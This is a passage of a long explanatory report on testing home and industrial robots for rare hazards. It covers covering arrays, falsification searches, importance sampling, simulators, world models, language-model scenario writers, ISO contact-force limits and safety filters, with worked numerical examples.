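The last few per cent matter if a robot has several faults. If a random set of tests has a 90% chance of triggering each of ten independent three-way failures, it will trigger nine on average but has only about a 35% chance of triggering all ten, whereas a three-way covering array will trigger them all. Random tests can do better when failures involve more factors than the array was designed to cover. In one of the guide's examples, an array for pairs included 43% of the combinations of four factors, while the same number of random tests included 50%. Fitting every pair into so few tests leaves less room for other combinations.

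Studies of actual bugs have also had mixed results. The guide concludes that covering arrays found more failures than random tests for most problems, and about as many for the rest. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports that a method that spreads random tests evenly over the possible inputs performs about as well as covering arrays, especially for failures that involve many factors.

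Covering arrays did better than chance for all four models in Wan and Wang's experiment, where 25 random tests per question found 40% to 46% of the vulnerable questions. Running the strongest distortions first did better still, finding 61% to 68%. Ordering the tests by which combinations had made the other models fail found 66% to 80%. This relied on expensive earlier tests of those models, though a company that updates its robots' control policy every month would already have similar records.

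For the falling cup, the list of factors matters more than the method of choosing tests. Eight random tests from the plan with four factors have a 66% chance of combining a wet table, a wrong estimate and a bump, and 35 have a 99% chance. The covering array always includes that combination in its eight tests, which take 27 minutes less than 35 random tests at one minute per test. Without the list, the tester would have to wait for the accident to happen in ordinary use, which would probably take millions of placements.

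## Can a directed search find the failures that random tests miss?

Testers write a covering array before the first test starts, and they choose random tests without using earlier results. If a robot's arm passes 2 cm from a child's hand in one run and 40 cm from it in the next, both runs count as passes, but the first is a strong hint about where to look for an accident. Falsification uses such hints to search, usually in simulation, for a scenario in which the robot breaks a stated requirement.

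### Lowering the margin

The tester turns the requirement into a number, the margin, which is positive when the robot meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it. The tester also decides which features of the scene may change, and within what limits. A program then runs one scene, records the smallest margin, changes the scene and runs it again. If the margin fell, the program keeps changing the scene in the same direction, and if it rose, the program tries a different one. The search stops when the margin drops below zero or the tester runs out of time.

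Suppose a gripper moves along a kitchen counter at 0.5 metres per second without reacting to people. After 1.2 seconds it passes a point 60 cm along. A child's hand starts half a metre from the gripper's path and moves straight towards that point at 1 metre per second, crossing the path at a right angle. The gripper has to stay at least 5 cm from the hand, so the margin is the closest distance between them minus 5 cm.

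The search may change two things: the time T, in seconds, at which the child starts to reach, and the height z, in centimetres, at which the hand passes above the gripper. The closest distance in centimetres is then

√((44.7 × (T - 0.7))² + z²).

| Run | Child starts to reach | Height above gripper | Closest distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 20 cm | 37.1 cm | 32.1 cm |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 20 cm | 24.1 cm | 19.1 cm |
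| 3 | 0.4 s | 10 cm | 16.7 cm | 11.7 cm |
| 4 | 0.8 s | 10 cm | 11.0 cm | 6.0 cm |
| 5 | 0.8 s | 0 cm | 4.5 cm | -0.5 cm |

The fifth run breaks the requirement. If the tester instead chose a random time in the first 10 seconds and a random height within 50 cm of the gripper's, only about 1 run in 570 would break the requirement.

This search was easy because it started where a change in timing changed the closest distance. If the child starts to reach more than 1.8 seconds after the gripper sets off, the gripper has already gone past, and starting even later makes no difference to the closest distance. A search that begins at 5 seconds gets the same distance at 4 and 6, which gives no indication of whether to try earlier or later starts. Programs therefore usually start from several different scenes or make occasional random jumps. Scoring each scene only as pass or fail would create the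 same problem everywhere outside the failures, because every scene there would get the same score.

A real simulator also provides no formula like the one above, so the program has to work from the scores alone. One common method, a genetic algorithm, keeps the scenes with the lowest margins, mixes their settings and tests the new scenes. The study of NVIDIA's GR00T in a simulated kitchen also used falsification, but to find unfinished tasks rather than injuries.

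### A simulated worker who looks for trouble

In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, Germany, Huck (2024) simulated six industrial robot cells and planted a flaw in each, such as a missing safeguard or a slow emergency stop. He then used this kind of search to look for actions by a virtual worker that would lead to injury.

At each step, the worker could combine one of six walking steps with one of six upper-body movements, so there are 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible eight-step sequences. Each search could try only 320 of them.

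A risk score guided the search. It was zero when the robot was nearly still. When the robot was moving but not touching the worker, the score was e^(-d), where d is the distance between them in metres. That gives 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.90 at 10 cm. On contact, the score was 1 plus the ratio of the estimated force to the limit for that part of the body. Any contact therefore scored higher than a near miss, and a blow to the face scored higher than an equally hard blow to the hand.

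In each of six cells, Huck ran ten searches guided by the risk score and ten using random movements. The random searches missed the planted hazard 7 times out of 60, and the guided searches missed it once. With so few misses, chance alone could produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. However, the guided search was faster in all six cells. On average, it needed about 56 sequences to find the hazard, compared with 105 for random movements, counting each miss as 320 sequences.

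The one guided search that failed did so in a typical way: it kept refining a harmless collision and missed a dangerous one. A pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when someone stepped in front of it, but a worker could still reach in from either side. The search found the right side first, where the worker could touch only a slow part of the arm, near its base. It never tried the left, where the arm moved fast enough to injure.

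A badly chosen score can mislead the search even more. In a separate case study, a program controlled a virtual worker and tried to make it collide with a mobile robot on a factory floor. One version of the program added up the risk scores over each run, which ended if there was a collision. It learned to cause one near miss after another, because together they earned more points than a collision. For example, if a near miss earned 0.9 points and a collision 2, three near misses would be worth more than a collision. Counting only the highest score in each run almost eliminated this behaviour.

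The search also found an accident that a person might not have thought of. The robot had laser scanners at the front and back, with a gap between the areas they covered. The virtual worker learned to wait for the robot to pass and then step into the gap.

Guided searches in the case study found far more collisions than random ones, but only slightly more kinds of collision. This matters for a robot that faces many rare hazards, because finding the same kind of accident a thousand times reveals only one flaw to repair. To find other kinds, engineers can repair that flaw and search again, or lower the search's score for scenes that resemble those it has already found.

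Guided search isn't always better than random search either. Huck later gave the worker realistic jobs, such as assembling a gearbox with the robot. When the robot had no safeguard, random search found more of the dangerous sequences, because they were common and the guided search kept returning to the same places. When he added a light curtain that stopped the robot, guided search found more, and its lead grew as he made the robot stop faster. A company whose home robot still has common hazards may therefore gain little from a guided search until it has fixed them.

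### Elbows and impossible plans

Many sequences of movements are impossible, such as a worker putting down a part before picking it up, and simulating them wastes time. Huck therefore wrote a simple model of the job that allowed only possible sequences. For one job, this left 17,441 sequences.

He then added the robot and its safeguards to the simple model and had a program check every sequence in it. This is close to exhaustive testing, but only of the simplified job. The program marked 22 of the 17,441 sequences as potentially dangerous, and the detailed simulation confirmed at least 21 of them.

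In the gearbox job, searches that used only the detailed simulation found 11 dangerous sequences that the simple model had classed as safe. In one, the worker reached for a part and accidentally pressed the robot's start button with an elbow. The simple model included only deliberate button presses. The detailed simulation included the worker's body, so this accident could occur without anyone having listed it beforehand.

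A simulator has an important advantage over a covering array, which can combine only listed factors. The simulator can also produce some unlisted combinations, provided that it represents the objects and bodies involved. To reproduce the robot vacuum accident in Changwon, for example, it would have to model hair.

A home robot's policy would be hard to include in the simple model. Huck notes that such models are difficult to build for systems containing neural networks, whose behaviour engineers don't fully understand. He recommends searching the simulation directly instead.

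Removing impossible sequences still leaves very unlikely ones, such as a child who dives at the robot's arm from across the room. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures that are likely as well as severe. Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer applied it to self-driving cars in 2018. The search program controls disturbances, such as sensor errors and people's movements. It earns points for causing a failure and loses points for each unlikely disturbance.

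The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose one accident requires a leap that happens once in a million runs, and another requires a wet floor and a turned head, each of which happens independently once in 100 runs. With base-10 logarithms, the first accident has a penalty of 6 and the second has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4, so the program ranks the second higher and the tester learns about the more likely accident first.

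Someone still has to supply those probabilities. A South Korean tester might give "adult asleep on the floor" a much higher probability than a Californian would. If a tester excludes that situation as implausible, the search will never find the accident, however dangerous the vacuum is.

### Making rare conditions common

Falsification finds an example of a failure but does not estimate how often it happens. To estimate that, a tester can use importance sampling, which means running dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur and giving each accident a smaller weight to compensate.

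Let P(x) be the probability of scene x in ordinary use, and q(x) its probability in the test. Let A(x) be 1 if the scene ends in an accident and 0 if it doesn't. After n tests, the estimated accident rate is

(1/n) × [A(x1) × P(x1)/q(x1) + ... + A(xn) × P(xn)/q(xn)].

The falling cup needed a misjudged edge (1 in 100), a slippery surface (1 in 50) and a bump (1 in 2,000), which coincide once in 10 million placements if they are independent. In a simulator, the tester can give each condition a probability of one half, so that all three coincide in 1 of every 8 tests. The weight of such a test is

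(1/10,000,000) / (1/8) = 8/10,000,000.

In 800 tests, the cup should fall about 100 times. The estimate is 100/800 × 8/10,000,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10 million. Its typical error is about 9%. Ordinary random tests would need more than a billion placements to be as precise.

The method works so well here because the tester already knew which three conditions mattered and how often each occurred. If people really bump the table once in 200 placements, the estimate is ten times too low. Multiplying the three frequencies is also wrong if slippery tables and bumps tend to occur together, as they do at parties.

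A more serious error occurs when the tester doesn't make a rare danger more common in the tests. Suppose a cat jumps onto the table once in a million placements and always knocks the cup off. The true accident rate is then about 11 in 10 million. If the tests include the cat only as often as it appears in real life, 800 of them will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will stay near 1 in 10 million, about one-eleventh of the true rate, and the results will still look precise.

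If the cat does appear, the estimated accident rate will be too high instead. A test with an accurate estimate of the edge, a dry table and no bump has a weight of about 7.8, because this everyday scene is much rarer among the tests than in real homes. One accident in such a test would raise the estimated accident rate to about 1 in 100. The average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would be correct, but a company would normally run it only once.

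If the test excludes cats, even that average will be too low. The sampling distribution has to give a nonzero probability to every scene that can occur and lead to an accident.

### Two thousand times fewer driving tests

The best-known demonstration of this approach comes from self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to cause dangerous situations for a car under test. Feng and Liu, who wrote the curse-of-rarity papers, both took part. The study made the cover of Nature, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the study.

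A drive contains many decisions by other drivers, and its weight is the product of the ratios P/q for all those decisions. If a tester made every driver a little more aggressive all the time, the product would become extremely small for some drives and extremely large for others, making the estimate useless. Feng and colleagues avoided this by leaving nearly all driver behavior as it is in ordinary traffic. They changed only the most critical nearby car, which at selected moments might make a dangerous move such as cutting in. They trained a neural network to set the probability of that move at each moment.

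The curse of rarity hampered the network's training, so the team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In a separate experiment, the team trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible, and the same filtering removed 99.3% of the time steps. That network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. In ordinary traffic, it crashed about once in 6 million drives. The trained traffic made it crash about 20,000 times as often, and the weights corrected for the difference. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million drives (76 million km) in ordinary traffic and 91,000 drives (about 36,000 km) in the trained traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer.

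The method also worked for a second driving program without further training, and at a simulated roundabout. With drives of 25 km, the saving fell to a factor of about 940.

The team then drove a real Lincoln car on two test tracks, with virtual traffic added to its view of the road. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million on each. The often quoted 100,000-fold speed-up comes from this comparison, in which the figures for ordinary traffic were calculated rather than measured.

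Feng and colleagues also show how a poor sampling distribution can give misleading results. In one version, the training program drew its examples from the distribution it was still learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Collecting examples from a fixed distribution solved the problem.

Later papers have built on this work. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as evidence that learning programs can actively expose failures. The paper also proposes a continuous measure of risk around the car, because rewards that come only with a crash are too rare to learn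 from. Huck used his risk score for the same reason.

A home-robot company would find it hard to copy the driving result. Feng and colleagues could calculate P from large recordings of ordinary traffic. A company would need similar records of how often children run past, cups stand near edges and guests spill drinks, and those rates vary from home to home. The driving tests also varied only other vehicles and the shape of the road, not weather or most other conditions, and many more kinds of things can go wrong in a kitchen.

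Without reliable frequencies, the company could still use a simulated family trained to provoke accidents, as the traffic was. The company would find failures this way, but it couldn't estimate how often they would happen in real homes.

### Searching a learned world

Building a simulated copy of every kitchen takes a lot of work, so some researchers instead use a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The policy responds to the predicted images with its next movement, and the cycle repeats. A search could in principle try thousands of scenes this way without an engineer modeling each object.

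The search would need the world model to predict failures where they actually occur. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models for this ability in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same policies from matching starting scenes in the world models and in a reference environment, which was either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. They used 6,900 reference runs to compare how the policies failed.

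For one test, the researchers found pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped sharply in a conventional simulator. The two scenes might differ only in the position, angle or size of an object. The researchers checked whether the world models predicted the drop. In RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the responses understated the change.

Such an error could easily make a search miss a failure. Suppose moving a laundry basket lowers a robot's real success rate from 90% to 30%, but the world model predicts 80%. The model correctly predicts a drop, so the search may still move towards the danger. But the search could then report that the robot copes well with the new position, even though the robot fails in most attempts.

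The world models also mispredicted why the robot failed. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth while carrying it to a basket, but the predicted images showed it trying to pick up the basket. An engineer relying on the prediction would try to improve the robot's choice of objects when the problem was its grip. In RoboTwin, the predicted frequencies of planning errors and handling errors were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model.

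Even the world model that best predicted which policies succeed more often was poor at predicting the stage where they fail. So a company can't assume that a model that ranks its policies correctly is also good enough to find failures. Zhang and colleagues measured whether robots completed tasks, so their results don't show how well the models would predict injuries.

Researchers can also create failures directly. *Guardian* (2025), a study of detecting failures from images, takes a simulated task and changes one randomly chosen step, or writes a plan that uses the wrong object or the wrong order. This provides many examples of known mistakes for training a detector. Unlike a falsification search, it doesn't look for the scenes that would cause a particular policy to make those mistakes.

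### Language models as scenario writers

An optimiser can move a cup or change when a child enters the room, but it can't add a balloon unless somebody has included balloons among the objects it can use. A language model can suggest objects that nobody listed. ARGOS, a system by Chen and colleagues, combines a language model with safety rules written by experts and is one of the more careful attempts to use this ability.

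The team's 48 starting situations involved vulnerable people, risky objects and difficult surroundings. ARGOS expanded them into 365 hazard scenarios, including the one with the hot soup.

Another scenario involved a rose and a balloon. A language model without the expert rules treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle and proposed a speed limit. ARGOS accounted for the thorns, which can burst a balloon at any speed, and proposed limiting the force of the robot's hand.

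Chen and colleagues compared ARGOS with two simpler methods. One gave a language model the starting situation and the robot's abilities and asked for hazards. The other also told it to reason in steps, first about the objects' weaknesses, then the robot's movements, then the consequences. All three methods used DeepSeek-V3.2, with GPT-4o as a check. Gemini 3 Pro judged the results, and three people with experience of safety-critical systems independently scored 108 scenarios without knowing which method had produced them.

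The table gives their average scores out of 10 for how well the scenarios revealed rare or hidden dangers.

| Method | Language model's score | Human reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

Human reviewers scored ARGOS only 0.8 points higher than the simple request, and their scores typically varied by more than 2 points around the average, so the improvement is modest.

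The human reviewers rated step-by-step reasoning lowest, but the language model rated its scenarios above those from the simple request. The reviewers called some of its scenarios "Correct Nonsense". For a delivery of hot water, it described slipping six times in slightly different words. A company that used one language model to write hazards and another to judge them could therefore collect hundreds of near-copies and believe it had covered many different hazards.

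Nobody ran the scenarios on a robot or in a simulator, so they are suggestions for tests, not observed failures. A sensible next step would be to build each scene in a simulator and use an optimiser to vary the distances and timing. These runs could show whether the robot spills the soup and how close the child has to be for that to happen.

### A game between attacker and defender

In June 2026, Dorofeev and colleagues proposed a game that combines searching for failures with fixing them. A red team tries to make a robot cause harm in a simulated copy of a particular home, and a blue team writes the robot's safety rules. Either team can be a person or an AI program.

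In each round, the red team proposes a physically possible sequence of events using the objects in the home and the movements the robot can make. If the simulation ends in harm, such as a broken vase, the red team scores a point and the blue team changes the robot's rules. It might forbid the robot to grip that vase from above. The red team then looks for a way around the new rule. The game ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the red team can't find another hazard.

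People could see from the record of the game why each rule exists, and the family could play again after buying new furniture. Letting people play the attacker is also a good idea, because a parent may know what a particular toddler does with a vase.

But Dorofeev and colleagues did not run the game. Their only experiment used the five videos of a can near the edge of a table, in which the model had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.69, so it missed almost a third of the unsafe frames. They blame the misses partly on having too few examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe, and reasonably hope the game will supply more.

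The game as described would also need a score for useful work, because a blue team could otherwise win by forbidding the robot to touch anything. With that score, the team would have to require the robot to clear the table, and some of the old hazards would return.

The ban on inventing objects keeps the game realistic for one home on one day. It also excludes anything a visitor brings, unless somebody adds it to the simulated home before the game starts.

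### Errors in the simulator

A search looks for the lowest margins, so it tends to find places where the simulator is wrong. Suppose a robot always stays 3 cm away from a person's hand, but the simulator's measurement of that distance has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. About 1 run in 740 will then show a false contact. A random sample of 100 runs probably won't include one, but a search that runs thousands of scenes and keeps the worst will collect these false contacts.

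Engineers can detect these false alarms by repeating the worst scenes with a real robot and a dummy hand. The opposite error is harder to detect because, if the simulator shows a comfortable margin where a real robot would hit the hand, the search moves on and engineers have no reason to repeat that scene.

Contact between robots and people is especially hard to simulate. Huck estimated collision force with a simplified model from industrial guidance. He warns that pressure is much harder to estimate than force, yet it matters when a narrow part of the robot pinches a finger against a worktop. In his first experiments, he also didn't simulate the worker's arms and instead counted any part of the robot within arm's reach as touched. This is cautious, but it produces collisions that a real person might avoid.

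His virtual workers were adults doing industrial jobs. A search for household accidents would need to simulate children who climb and grab, cats, and older people who lose their balance. If the simulated child only runs past, the search can find a collision, but it can't find an accident in which a child hangs from the robot's arm and tips it over.

### When the search finds nothing

A failure that engineers have reproduced on a real robot proves that the robot can fail in that way, whatever method found it. A search that finds none proves much less, because the danger may lie outside the limits of the search, in a part of the scene that the simulator leaves out, or on the side of the robot that the search never tried.

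The zero-failure bound applies only to random trials. A directed search chooses each scene based on previous results, so even 10,000 searched scenes without an accident give no upper limit on the accident rate.

A company could instead plant flaws to measure how well its search finds them, as Huck did. His guided search found the planted hazard in 59 of 60 attempts. Suppose the company's search does equally well, and before searching, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its robot has a serious hazard. If every possible hazard resembled the planted ones, an unsuccessful search would lower that chance to under 2%. But if a hazard, when present, had an even chance of involving something the simulator doesn't contain, the same result would lower the chance only to about 34%.

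Running the same search for longer would hardly change the second figure. Even a perfect search of that simulator would leave a one in three chance of a serious hazard. To reduce that chance further, the company would have to discover which missing features matter, such as softer contacts, children who climb or hair on the floor, and then add them to the simulator.

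## What protects people in situations that nobody tested?

A maker can't test a situation that nobody has thought of, but it can build the robot so that fewer of those situations end in injury. A light, slow arm hits a child gently however the collision happens, so the tester doesn't have to predict that a child might run in from the hall or climb out of a cupboard.

### How hard the arm can hit

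Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain how engineers turn a limit on pain into a limit on speed. They treat the arm and the part of the body it hits as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents skin and muscle, which compress during the blow. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring holds an energy of

E = ½ × m × v², where m = (mR × mH) / (mR + mH).

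Here v is the arm's speed, and mR and mH are the effective masses of the arm and the body part. The rest of the arm's energy goes into moving the person. If the tissue has stiffness k and starts to hurt at a force F, it can absorb F²/(2k) before it hurts, so E has to stay below this value.

Under the ISO method, an arm's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it carries. Suppose a light arm and a heavy arm each hit an adult's abdomen at 1 metre per second. The light arm has 4 kg of moving parts and holds a half-kilogram cup, so its effective mass is 2.5 kg. The heavy arm has 30 kg of moving parts and holds a 5 kg pot, so its effective mass is 20 kg.

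ISO gives the abdomen an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 110 newtons. The limit doubles to 220 newtons for contact shorter than half a second, and within that limit the abdomen can absorb 220² / (2 × 10,000) = 2.4 joules. The light arm delivers about half that energy (1.2 joules), and the heavy arm delivers nearly three times that energy (6.7 joules).

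The same formula gives the highest speed at which each arm stays within the limits. The table uses ISO's values from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), which lists them for 12 body regions.

| Body part | Force limit | Top speed, light arm | Top speed, heavy arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 220 N | 1.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
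| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.5 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a worktop | 140 N | 0.32 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.19 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The limit for a trapped hand is lower because the contact lasts longer. The hand also can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating it as infinitely heavy. For the face, the table lists the limit for lasting contact as a precaution.

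A lighter robot arm helps a lot when it hits a person's abdomen or trapped hand. It makes little difference when it hits a free hand, which weighs so little that a light or heavy arm would knock it aside.

A robot arm moving just above a kitchen worktop is level with an adult's abdomen and a five-year-old's face. The light arm could move at 1.4 metres per second near the adult but only 0.19 near the child. If the maker can't trust the robot to tell adults from children, it has to use the lower speed near everyone. Reaching across a 60 cm worktop then takes about three seconds instead of less than half a second.

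Padding can recover some of this speed. By the same formula, a pad a third as stiff as the face would double the top speed, as long as the blow doesn't flatten it completely. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured safe speeds for two industrial arms with and without soft skins, using force limits of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 afterwards.

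Software can help too. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi showed in simulation that a controller can make an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which permits higher speeds. But that protection depends on working software and sensors, unlike the protection from an arm that is physically light.

### Factory limits in a home

These contact limits first appeared in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried them over unchanged into the 2025 edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the companion standard for robot makers, ISO 10218-1, excludes consumer products for domestic use and service robots that interact with the public. A home-robot maker can use these limits, but they were not meant for home robots.

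The force and pressure limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Pain starts well before injury, so the limits leave a safety margin, but the study doesn't show how large that margin is for a toddler or a frail 85-year-old.

The estimate of the arm's effective mass is also rough, because the true value changes with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO's formula is often too cautious but underestimates the mass in some poses, so the robot may move too fast.

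ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts*, a draft for machines in general, would add limits on energy. The proposed limit for the mildest group of brief impacts is 0.18 joules per square centimetre. The draft covers the body only up to the shoulders, so it leaves out the child's face at the worktop.

Even so, a speed limit applies in all 8.3 billion scenes of the worked count, whatever the lighting, the floor layout or the person's activity. If the limit is low enough for the most sensitive body part, a blunt blow from the robot's arm should be harmless in all of them. But if 20 of the 200 combinations of object and state are dangerous in themselves, such as a sharp knife or a hot pan, about 830 million scenes still contain a danger that the speed limit hardly affects.

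### Dangers that a gentle arm still carries

A 200-gram cup of tea moving at 0.19 metres per second has less than a hundredth of a joule of kinetic energy, but if the tea is at 80 °C, it gives off about 36,000 joules of heat as it cools to body temperature. A tight lid would do far more to prevent a scald than a slower arm, and would help whether the cup slipped, the child bumped it or the robot braked too hard.

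The limits don't work for knives, for a different reason. Pressure is force divided by area, and the ISO force limits assume a contact area of about 1 square centimetre. A knife tip might touch only a hundredth of that. By the same rough calculation, the light arm's top speed near a face would fall from 19 centimetres per second to 2 millimetres per second, which is too slow for any chore.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. Companies that install such robots for shared work now also have to measure the forces and pressures of contact. In a home, the application changes every time the robot picks something up, and an arm that is safe with a sponge may not be safe with a knife.

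A robot can stay within every limit on contact force and still create a fire hazard, for example by leaving a tea towel beside a hot burner.

A standing robot stores energy that it releases if it falls. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor stores about 235 joules, roughly 100 times what the abdomen can absorb in a brief blow. An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass at 90 cm stores about 700 joules. Only part of this energy would reach a person underneath, but even a small part could be more than their body can absorb.

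Makers have tried several designs to protect people from falling robots, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like a demolished building. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low. Its co-founder says the robot "will not fall", but a low base can't guarantee that at the top of a staircase.

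A raised load also stores energy, about 49 joules for a 5 kg pot held a metre above the floor, so a maker could forbid the robot to lift heavy things above waist height when someone is near. Software can also give the arm's controller an energy budget and cut off its power when the budget runs out. Zanella and colleagues warn that a budget set too low may stop the chore halfway, while one set too high may let the robot release a dangerous amount of energy at once.

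### Keeping the robot out of the kitchen

To rule out the dangers that gentle movement doesn't prevent, a maker can restrict the robot's operational domain, for example so that it never uses the stove, goes near stairs or works around unattended children.

Applied to the worked count, suppose these rules remove hot objects (one of four states), five sharp or flammable objects out of 50, two of ten actions, one floor layout with stairs out of six, and unattended children as one of six kinds of nearest person. The share of scenes that remains is

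3/4 × 45/50 × 8/10 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 37.5%.

The rules make 5.2 billion scenes harmless if the robot stays out of them. Narrowing the domain this way is useful because it removes many of the worst scenes. It doesn't make exhaustive testing possible, because one robot would still need about 5,900 years to test the other 3.1 billion.

The bans reduce a robot's usefulness more than you might expect from the list, because a robot can't finish a chore if any of its steps is forbidden. If each step independently has a one in ten chance of being forbidden, only 35% of ten-step chores contain no forbidden step. Clearing the table after dinner, for example, may involve a steak knife, a candle and half a cup of tea. The bans also most affect people who would benefit from the help, such as parents of small children and older people who have trouble climbing stairs.

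Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than others. A stair gate keeps a robot off the stairs even if its cameras fail, but a ban on working near unattended children works only if the robot notices them. If a child wanders in alone five times a day and the robot overlooks one visit in 100, it will break the rule about once every 20 days. Even when it notices the child, it may be in the middle of a task that it can't stop immediately.

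### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter also restricts the robot, but from moment to moment. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which uses camera images to work out which areas a robot should avoid, without being given a map or a list of hazards beforehand.

CORE first sends the image to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text. The model picks out objects that matter for safety and writes rules about them using the four terms "on", "near", "around" and "between". A wet-floor sign makes the area around it unsafe, and a row of traffic cones makes the gaps between them unsafe, even if a robot could fit through. A second program finds these objects in the image and marks the unsafe areas on a floor grid of 20 cm squares.

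The filter then limits how fast the robot may approach the nearest boundary. In the experiments, the robot's speed towards the boundary, in metres per second, could be at most a quarter of its distance in metres. Two metres away, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 20 centimetres the limit is 5 centimetres per second, and at the boundary the robot has to stop. If the policy's movement is within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest movement within the limit.

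The filter does not depend on which policy it is correcting or what the user asked for. A correct boundary around a wet floor still keeps the robot out after an update or a request that no tester imagined. In the worked count, the same boundary applies to all ten actions and all nine settings of speed and grip, so it covers 90 scenes. But the robot still has to draw the boundary correctly in the 92 million scenes that differ in other ways.

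Ravichandran and colleagues tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. They ran six tasks five times each. In three of the tasks, they deliberately gave the robot a destination that would take it into an unsafe area. A filter that only avoided obstacles let the robot through in all 15 of these runs. CORE stopped it in 13 of them, and let it finish 13 of the 15 harmless runs.

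One of the four failures came from an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other three came from misplaced boundaries or misidentified objects. The filter itself never failed, but after only 13 correct stops in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 21%.

The vision-language model also takes 4.1 seconds to produce its rules. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 2 metres, and a running child could cover 12 metres. In two of 60 simulated runs, the model identified the hazard too late. A model that reasoned for longer took 26.6 seconds and was less accurate on 100 test images.

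CORE's mathematical guarantee assumes that a new boundary never suddenly encloses the robot, but a child running up to the robot would break that assumption. The guarantee also covers only 90% of journeys, so a home robot that crosses the hall ten times a day could enter an unsafe area about once a day and still meet it.

### A rule that still fits and a response that still works

In October 2026, Tsai and colleagues proposed that home robots should keep to their safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when they can't finish the chore. They call this goal open-world safety and set two conditions for it, which have to hold for as long as the danger lasts.

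The first is that the rule the robot follows still fits the situation. A rule that keeps the arm away from a glass pitcher stops fitting once a lamp cord catches around the handle. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to treat a fact it hasn't checked as unknown instead of safe. In their proposal, a restriction on a dirty cloth would stay in force until the robot had evidence that this particular cloth was clean, no matter how many other chores it did in between.

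The second condition is that the robot still has a safe response. Suppose it carries a full bowl of soup at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and can slow down at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared without spilling. By the earlier formula for braking distance, it needs 35 cm to stop. If someone steps out of a doorway 25 cm ahead and stands still, the robot cannot brake without either hitting them or spilling the soup. Its rule against doing either is correct, but the robot can no longer follow it by braking.

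The robot has to prevent this earlier, by slowing down slightly before the doorway. At 0.4 metres per second it needs only 24 cm to stop, so it can still stop safely without predicting who will step out, or why.

A model that can interpret the scene may react too slowly, so Tsai and colleagues suggest pairing it with a small, fast safety component. The fast component still needs information about the hazard, such as the bowl being hot. They assume that a faulty policy can't bypass the safety system, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to act.

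A robot that can't continue safely needs a fallback action, such as stopping, backing away, or putting down what it is holding. Fallbacks are practical to test because there are few of them. In the worked count, testing "put it down" for all 200 combinations of object and state on all five surfaces takes 1,000 tests, or about 17 hours at one minute each. One reliable fallback could then end many different chores safely. But a robot may need it in any posture, or with a child beside the only free surface, and these conditions add more combinations to test.

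Tsai and colleagues want testers to distinguish a chore that ends safely but unfinished from an accident or an unnecessary refusal. Many current tests wrongly score all three as failures. Nobody yet knows how many unfamiliar scenes a robot built this way would handle.

### Learning from real homes

A robot that can wait safely can also ask a person for help. A remote worker can look at a tangled cord and guide the robot's arm, as 1X plans to do for chores that NEO hasn't learned. The worker can't catch a cup that is already falling, so the robot still needs a good fallback of its own.

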